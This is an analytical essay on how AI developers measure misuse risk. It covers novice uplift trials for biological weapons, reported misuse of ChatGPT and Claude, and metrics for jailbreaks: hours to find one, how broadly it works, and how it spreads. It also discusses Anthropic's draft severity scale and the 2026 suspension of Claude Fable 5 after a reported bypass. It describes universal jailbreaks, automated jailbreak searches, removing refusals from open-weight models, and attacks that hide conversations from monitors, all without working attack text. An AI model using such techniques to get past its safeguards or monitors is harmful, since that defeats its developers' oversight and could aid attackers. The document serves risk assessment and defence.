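The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22% and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This suggests novices failed to get much of the help the models could give. Future systems that need less skilful questioning could increase uplift even without more knowledge of biology.

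Scientists disagree about how long the manual work would remain a barrier if the advice were good. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting its genetic material into cells. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to recognize why a delicate experiment failed and fix it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, agree that diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years to learn. But they estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks or months.

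The main disagreement is over whether an attacker needs judgment that takes years to develop. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial supports them to some extent, since more than half the novices with only the internet kept cells alive. It also supports the sceptics, because about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues rely mainly on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, and neither that nor the trial shows what a determined person could do in two years.

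### Who actually asks

Everyone in these studies was a volunteer, so the results can't show how many people with harmful intentions ask a model for help. Company records can help, including the conversations mentioned earlier, in which hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about biological weapons and poisons. The Wall Street Journal published its investigation of these conversations on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

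The Decoder adds that OpenAI classified GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. OpenAI did not report any of the users to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. A company spokesperson said its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

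The investigation shows that the number of people who ask is not close to zero, and that some of them got the help. Their intentions remain unclear, and the investigation gives almost no information about how likely they are to carry out an attack. Even if 300 people had asked and none had ever attempted an attack, the 95% interval for the chance that such a person attempts one would reach 1.2%, 120 times the one in 10,000 in the invented example.

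Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Several had evaded its regional restrictions.

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to an unauthorized platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. The platform's developers had set up another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

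The filters worked better against a researcher who was studying how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. They moved the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help over several weeks was mostly clerical. For a third user, the much more capable Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The last two cases involved toxins, and the filters let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to block work on known weapons and assistance to novices, not research that might also lead to new medicines.

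These cases undermine the assumption that experts don't try to get around safeguards. They don't show that the experts were planning an attack, and they can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases. A more systematic search gives a better idea of the proportions. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

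Anthropic's cases and the ChatGPT conversations probably involve different kinds of people. Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, since a skilled attacker can present the work as legitimate research. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, similarly said that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Counts of openly dangerous questions therefore mostly capture ordinary attackers and curious people, and may miss the experts who matter most for worst-case risk.

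Other kinds of attack provide clearer evidence of people acting on a model's help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon, but the group had completed every step of developing one except the last.

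Hacking requires no laboratory work that could stop a beginner. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. Its September report describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. If Anthropic is right, an expert's success at getting help with hacking is much stronger evidence about ordinary attackers than the same success in biology.

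### Which standard to use

The main argument for judging a model by its worst case is that attackers are not a random sample of users. A person who wants to start an epidemic may spend months on the problem, try several models and change her approach after each refusal, so the average success rate over all users is a poor estimate of hers. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. GovAI likewise wants researchers to start designing trials with experts.

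This argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible. A company can study 200 frauds and improve its filters before the next 200, but improving them after a pandemic would be too late. It is therefore reasonable to demand protection against an attack that has never happened, even if its estimated probability is very low.

People who prefer to judge by typical use reply that hired experts don't represent likely attackers well. Virologists are few, hardly any of them want to hurt people, and those who do may need little help. If Amy Chang is right that a persistent user can get past any model's safeguards, a standard that rejects a model after one expert gets through would rule out every model. Strict filters also have drawbacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

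The counterargument is that even a few attackers can pose a serious risk when each could do enormous harm. In the invented biological example, with only 100 people and an 80% success rate, the result ranged from negligible to catastrophic depending on the size of the harm. The scarcity of malicious experts is a reason to expect few attacks, but it doesn't limit how much harm one attack could do.

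The difficulty of laboratory work is a stronger argument, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence for it. But this argument applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and hardly at all to people who already have the skills. It also doesn't apply to hacking or fraud. A developer who relies on it for biology should expect to repeat the trial as models improve.

Which standard to use should therefore depend on the type of harm. For fraud, where many people try and each success does limited damage, the success rate among actual users is more useful. For a pathogen that could spread around the world, the worst case should carry more weight. Developers need to know whether such an attack can succeed and how much time and skill it takes.

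A developer can also apply different standards to different users. Anthropic concluded from the two toxin cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anonymous customers would face strict filters, while a verified vaccine researcher could still get help. But the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists too, so checking their qualifications would not have been enough. The company would also have to look at where they worked and what the research was for.

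## Effort, breadth and spread: measures between one success and a rate

Developers seldom have a success rate for the most skilled attackers, because expert campaigns are slow and expensive, and often they have only one success by one expert. They can learn much more from that success if the expert records how many hours she worked before she succeeded (effort), how many harmful tasks her technique unlocks (breadth), and how easily others could obtain and repeat it (likely spread).

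Suppose the virologist in the invented example succeeded after two days. If her technique works on only one question and she keeps it secret, an attacker would have to do similar work for every question he needs answered. If it works on all of them and somebody posts it on a web forum, he needs a few minutes. The answer in her transcript could be the same in both cases.

### Hours to the first success

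The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

Part of that increase arose because the experts broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the later model. They spent the ten minutes finding and applying the public attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to invent an attack for the later model.

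One timing per model is also weak evidence. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour, one success after seven hours gives a 95% interval for the average time of about 1.9 to 280 hours. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true increase between the two models is 1.1 times to about 1,600 times. Experts' times probably vary less than this, since finding a jailbreak isn't pure luck, but two timings are too few to show how much less.

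The effort needed to break a model varies widely, even among models of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for recent models from different companies. Davies also mentions one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company's report that its model withstood experts for hours and a social media user's report of breaking the same model in minutes can therefore both be true.

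The institute's 2026 results mostly concern hacking. In six hours, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI acknowledges in GPT-5.6's safety document that the institute found universal jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing, often within hours.

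### Contests with hundreds of attackers

Anthropic measured effort on a larger scale when it developed its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. None of them met the condition for winning, which was to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

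The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak.

The two versions could have had the same success rate, so the results don't show that the second was weaker. If each person's effort counts as one campaign, no successes in 183 campaigns against the first version is compatible with a rate of up to 2.0%, and one success in 339 against the second gives an interval of 0.0075% to 1.6%.

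The total hours were also spread across many people, who averaged about 16 hours each in the first contest and about 11 in the second. One person working for 3,000 hours, about a year and a half full-time, could build on what she learned, so her failure would be better evidence about the worst case than the failures of 183 people who each worked briefly.

Anthropic put later versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 when it released that model in May 2025. Anthropic's report assessing those safeguards draws on the large-scale testing of earlier versions and also covers tests of the pre-release version, a bug bounty and plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. The British institute attacked the classifiers too, and Davies says it worked with Anthropic to fix what it found.

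According to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, without finding a universal jailbreak. If success is equally likely in every hour, 1,000 hours without one is still compatible with an average of only about 270 hours to find one. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually.

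### Whose hours?

The attackers were different in the GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 tests, so the results can't show that one model is hundreds of times harder to break than the other, even though they appear to. The British institute had help from OpenAI that no real attacker would have. Its experts knew the exact wording of the safety policy, could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each message. This access would reduce the hours needed to break the model.

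Computer time and expert time are also hard to compare. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, and after further work on the safeguards it solved none. Experts at the institute still found other universal jailbreaks within hours.

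Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His team has attacked models for two years, and its methods have become more sophisticated as the defences have improved. If the safeguards and the attackers both become twice as good, the measured time may not change, even though the model is much safer against a beginner.

Attackers can also use AI models, which are improving quickly. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking and a target language model, using four published attack methods and 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

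The hours that experts needed to break a model last year may therefore overstate the time needed today, even if the model hasn't changed, because an attacker with a better AI assistant can break it sooner. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as target models become more capable than they are. If that happens, a company could be reassured that its human testers take longer to break each new model, while an attacker using a strong AI assistant could still break them quickly.

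Evidence from human attackers casts some doubt on the idea that more capable models resist attack better. In a public competition run with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Panfilov and colleagues put the figure at 83%, but only after leaving out four early Llama models that were unusually hard to break for their ability. They attribute such exceptions to heavy safety training. This fits Davies's view that the recent gains come mainly from companies' investment in training and filters.

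Reports of effort should therefore also give the date and the AI tools the attackers used. Developers could rerun an old test on an old model with new attacking tools to show how quickly a measured number of hours goes out of date.

### One technique, many tasks

Breadth matters most when an attacker needs many answers. If a project needs 20 answers and each requires its own narrow jailbreak, at five hours apiece, the attacker would spend 100 hours. A universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find might cover all 20.

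But few techniques work on everything. If a jailbreak works on 90% of the questions in an area, and its successes are independent, the chance that it works on all 20 is only 12%. The attacker would probably have to find another way to get one or two answers, and these may be the ones the developer has protected most carefully.

Testers estimate breadth from a sample of tasks, so the estimate has the same uncertainty as any other measured rate. If a jailbreak works on ten out of ten test questions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 69% to 100%. Calling a technique "universal" is therefore a judgment based on its success on all or nearly all of the tasks tried.

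The quality of the answers matters as well as the number. The UK AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks whose answers are almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI first checks whether a technique produces forbidden answers to several requests, then tries it on long hacking tasks. With OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and the blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so it was useless only because of the blocking.

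A narrow jailbreak may not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only into this margin or slightly beyond it. One of them had led to the model's withdrawal earlier that month, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute.

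### From one expert to everybody

The first person to find a universal jailbreak has to do the work of discovering it. If she publishes it, everybody else can skip that work. For example, the British institute's experts needed ten minutes for the earlier model, using an attack that somebody else had already invented.

Publishing a jailbreak increases the danger most when getting help is the attacker's main obstacle, and less when the steps that follow are hard. In the previous section's hypothetical group of 990 ordinary attackers and 10 experts, the ordinary attackers got help 1% of the time and accounted for 0.001 expected attacks. If a published jailbreak raised that 1% to 50%, they would account for about 0.05, which is 50 times as many but still only a tenth of the experts' 0.5. If the task were hacking instead, and 5% of the ordinary attackers who got help could carry out an attack,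 the same jailbreak would raise their expected attacks from about 0.5 to 25.

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can limit an attack's spread by changing the safeguards for all users at once. After the report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases lack the detail a hacker would need. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

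The 99% applies to the technique in the report, and a variation might work better. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that the British institute had found in GPT-5.6, but the institute expects that more testing would turn up similar ones. Patching makes attackers search again, perhaps for seven hours each time. Patches also need maintenance, because a later update may undo them. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI retested the jailbreaks from earlier rounds for GPT-6 Astra.

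Account bans can stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak but needs to use it many times. In a difficult test that OpenAI built for GPT-5.6, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples. If the system had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each conversation, an attacker would have a 0.03% chance of getting through five unnoticed. The chances aren't independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because a technique that hides one conversation from the monitor will probably hide the next. A banned user can also try to open another account.

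Keeping a jailbreak secret also helps, but only until somebody else discovers it. Anthropic started a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 privately. However, outsiders can't check findings that are kept secret. The British institute, for instance, doesn't name the two models in its comparison of ten minutes with seven hours, so a customer can't use the result to choose between them.

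None of these limits works well for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove the model's refusals and switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't patch the copies. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models to prepare for their experiment. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were about 15 times as easy to break as closed ones.

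A successful attack on an open-weight model is therefore permanent, and testers can treat the model's full ability as available to anyone with the computers to run it. The institute estimated in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so strong safeguards on a closed model can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only roughly that long, giving others time to prepare.

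### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It covers only hacking. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were helping to develop it. A tester scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | A high score means | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts in hacking | Existing tools can do the same |
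| Breadth | It works on many kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs little skill with AI models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

Discoverability depends partly on the hours of effort needed to find the technique, and ease of weaponization depends partly on the hours needed to turn it into an attack. The axes also separate skill with language models from knowledge of hacking, since a jailbreak may require a lot of one and none of the other.

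The tester adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", and the draft has no measurements showing that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another.

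A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a database attack that common tutorials already explain gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that let a model find it today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. The level can therefore fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak, for instance when a free tool becomes able to do the same thing.

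Reliability, which is a success rate, affects the score in two ways. If a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, the capability gain is lower. In the outline that Anthropic published on 30 June, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, while one that works on the first or second try scores high. The draft doesn't assign points to particular success rates, so two testers could give different scores to a jailbreak that works one time in ten.

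Having to retry may hinder an attacker less when a computer can check the results. A program could run the retries overnight and test which of the resulting attacks work. An attacker in biology usually can't check an answer that easily, so unreliable results would hinder them more.

Reliability matters least when testers reconsider the provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. Anthropic lists several reasons for raising it, such as a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. Another is a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in common software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. One verified success can therefore outweigh a low success rate, which is sensible for a flaw that an attacker needs to find only once. But because testers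 can't lower the level at this step, they can't correct a mistake in the original scoring that made a jailbreak look too serious.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticized the June outline for leaving out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The essay's other main objection is that AI companies shouldn't run a system that rates their own products. Both objections seem fair, though the essay's author has a stake in the argument as a co-founder of a rival scoring project at OWASP, a software-security organization.

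The essay also draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a 0-to-10 rating of ordinary software flaws that Anthropic cites as a precedent. Organizations used those ratings to decide what to fix first, although a high rating doesn't show that anyone is exploiting the flaw. Security specialists later added a separate estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but Anthropic's four axes include no such estimate.

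On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, without naming Anthropic's scale. In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### From hours to a risk estimate

A severity level helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't show whether the model as a whole is safe enough to release. A developer can address that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Clymer and colleagues (2025) work through one for a hypothetical AI assistant.

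The developer enters the effort that red-teamers needed into its uplift model to estimate how many attackers the extra work would deter and how much harm the rest would do with the assistant's help. It then compares the result with the level of risk it is willing to accept, and keeps updating the estimate after release.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding without the assistant and a 0.05% chance with it. The red-teamers find that getting all the necessary answers takes 200 hours, and the developer estimates that only 100 of the 1,000 people would persist that long. The other 900 carry on without the assistant. The last row of the table shows what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that cuts the work to five hours, so that 800 people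 use it:

| Situation | People who get the help | Expected attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Safeguards that cost 200 hours | 100 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Published jailbreak, 5 hours | 800 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

If the developer accepted at most 0.05 added attacks per year, the assistant would pass with its safeguards intact, but the published jailbreak would push it over the limit if it worked all year. If the extra risk built up evenly, the developer would have about 13 days to patch the jailbreak before the year's total exceeded 0.05. A measured number of hours can therefore be used to set a deadline for the team that responds to new jailbreaks.

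Assuming an even build-up is optimistic, because an attacker could collect all the answers on the first day and keep them. The 200-hour figure may also be wrong, because it depends on who the developer hired and which AI tools they had.

The weakest assumption, though, is how many attackers would persist, because red-teamers can measure how long the work takes but not how many people would give up. If 300 people persisted instead of 100, the assistant would add 0.12 attacks per year, more than twice the limit, even if the red-team results stayed the same. The people who persist are probably also more capable than the average attacker. If the original 100 had a 0.2% chance of success with the assistant's help instead of 0.05%, the assistant would add 0.19 attacks per year.

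Developers could replace some of this guesswork with evidence from their own records, such as how long users kept trying after their requests were blocked and how many banned users came back. But those records would include few people who were seriously planning an attack, and the estimate depends on how persistent those people are.

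## What one success justifies doing: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

When somebody reports a successful attack, the developer usually has to respond before anyone knows how serious it is. If it acts and there was no serious danger, it has paid for nothing. If it does nothing and the danger was real, people suffer harm that it could have prevented. Acting is the better choice when:

odds of serious danger > cost of acting needlessly ÷ cost of failing to act

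The rule comes from comparing the average losses from two mistakes: failing to act when the danger is serious, and acting when it isn't. The loss from failing to act is the harm that the action would have prevented, minus the loss the action itself would have caused. If the probability of serious danger is *p*, the average loss from failing to act is *p* times that amount, and the average loss from acting needlessly is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm.

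Suppose a developer thinks the odds of a serious danger are 1 to 99. A red-teamer then succeeds, and her success is five times as likely if the danger is real. The odds rise to 5 to 99, or about 1 to 20. The developer has four possible responses, with these invented costs over the next month:

| Response | Cost if needless | Cost of failing to act | Act if the odds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent retest | $0.1 million | $100 million | 1 to 1,000 |
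| Closer monitoring | $1 million | $200 million | 1 to 200 |
| Patch | $10 million | $500 million | 1 to 50 |
| Withdrawal | $500 million | $1 billion | 1 to 2 |

At odds of 1 to 20, the success justifies the retest, the monitoring and the patch, but not withdrawal, which requires odds about ten times as high.

The same developer should withdraw the model if the evidence is stronger or the possible harm is worse. If the success were 50 times as likely from a seriously dangerous model as from a safer one, instead of five times, the odds of serious danger would rise to about 1 to 2. If failing to withdraw a dangerous model would cost $100 billion, as it might with a pathogen, the threshold for withdrawal would fall to 1 to 200, and the original success would be more than enough to justify it.

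A good patch makes withdrawal harder to justify. In this example, if the danger is real, withdrawal prevents $1.5 billion of harm (the $1 billion in the table plus the $500 million cost of withdrawal), and the patch prevents $510 million. Withdrawal prevents $990 million more harm than the patch but costs $490 million more, so the developer should prefer it only if the probability of serious danger is about 50% or higher.

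A three-day pause can require as much evidence as a month-long one, because it costs a tenth as much but also prevents only about a tenth of the harm if the harm builds up evenly. Less evidence is needed if attackers would rush to use the bypass before a patch arrives. If half the month's harm would come in the first three days, a three-day pause would cost $50 million and prevent $750 million of harm, so it would be worthwhile at odds above 1 to 14.

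A company and a government can agree on the evidence and still disagree about withdrawal, because the company loses the revenue while other people suffer most of the harm from a hacking campaign. If the company counts only a tenth of the $1.5 billion of harm, it will never think a $500 million withdrawal worthwhile, however sure it is of the danger. A government that counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the company's losses will want a withdrawal once serious danger is about 3% likely.

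### From release to suspension

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed in this way. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only a small group of organizations that defend computer systems could use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

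Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. When Fable 5's filters detected a hacking request, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety document explains that, when the filters worked, the public got roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8. A bypass would be dangerous to the extent that it gave users more hacking ability than that.

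By 11 June, researchers at Amazon had found one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

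*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The calls would have been much stronger evidence than a single discovery if each company had found a jailbreak independently, but would have added almost nothing if they were all about Amazon's report. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

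Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source close to the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

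The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so an order aimed at foreign users led it to switch both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Export controls may also have been the wrong legal tool. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites specialists who doubted that the rules cover a model that people use remotely.

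On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That is reasonable if the government knows who the users are, because a bypass adds little risk when users already have permission to do what it unlocks.

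### What the evidence showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic accepts that this happened, which is enough to show that a bypass was possible. The disagreement is over whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. The company later tested other models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models.

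Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls and argued that several other models could review code in a similar way. This support is useful, but Anthropic chose Moussouris, and the letter makes a general point about other models without giving results from a repeat of Amazon's test.

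Anthropic also pointed to its testing before the release. It says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the UK institute had made early progress toward one.

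As with the bug bounty, the hours spent testing don't rule out that a universal jailbreak could be found much faster. If testing took 3,000 hours, the average time to find one could still be only about 810 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person.

These hours are also weak evidence about narrow jailbreaks, since Anthropic's reported result is about universal ones. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks probably existed. Amazon's success therefore didn't contradict the earlier tests, and anyone who believed them should have expected something like it.

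Anthropic says the filter it trained after the suspension blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company doesn't say how much more often. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocked an extra 0.5%, that would be 50,000 requests a day.

Several of these claims have little or no public support from anyone else:

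| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 identified flaws and demonstrated one exploit | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic accepts it |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | General agreement from security professionals |
| Thousands of hours produced no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | No published results from the other testers cited |
| The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No independent figure cited |
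| Government testers think the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | No statement from the testers cited |

The testers in the last row work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Jacobs also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards, but gives no results.

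The government's later decision is consistent with Anthropic's account but does not confirm its details. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the controls were withdrawn after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The evaluation may have included a judgment about the filters, but it may also have rested on Anthropic's promises about future cooperation.

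### The government's reasons

Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be accurate, since Lutnick could have named a feared use without giving evidence that it was likely.

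David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller explanation on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly". Sacks described this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government, so parts of it are second-hand.

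His argument holds only if the bypass unlocked the cyberweapon. If it unlocked only what Opus 4.8 could already do, the guardrails failed, but the bypass did not give access to the dangerous abilities.

In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and didn't need one. If CAISI assessed the bypass before 5 p.m. on 12 June, it had about a day to do so.

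Officials may have been worried before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over the list of organizations with access to Mythos, which included a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. If they already thought serious danger fairly likely, modest evidence could take them past their threshold for acting. The Pentagon had also put Anthropic on a security blacklist after a dispute over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order.

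*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used Amazon's jailbreak. Tom's Hardware instead describes the report as saying that the government suspected the group of having accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The claim would have changed the odds a great deal if true, but it remains unverified and deserves little weight.

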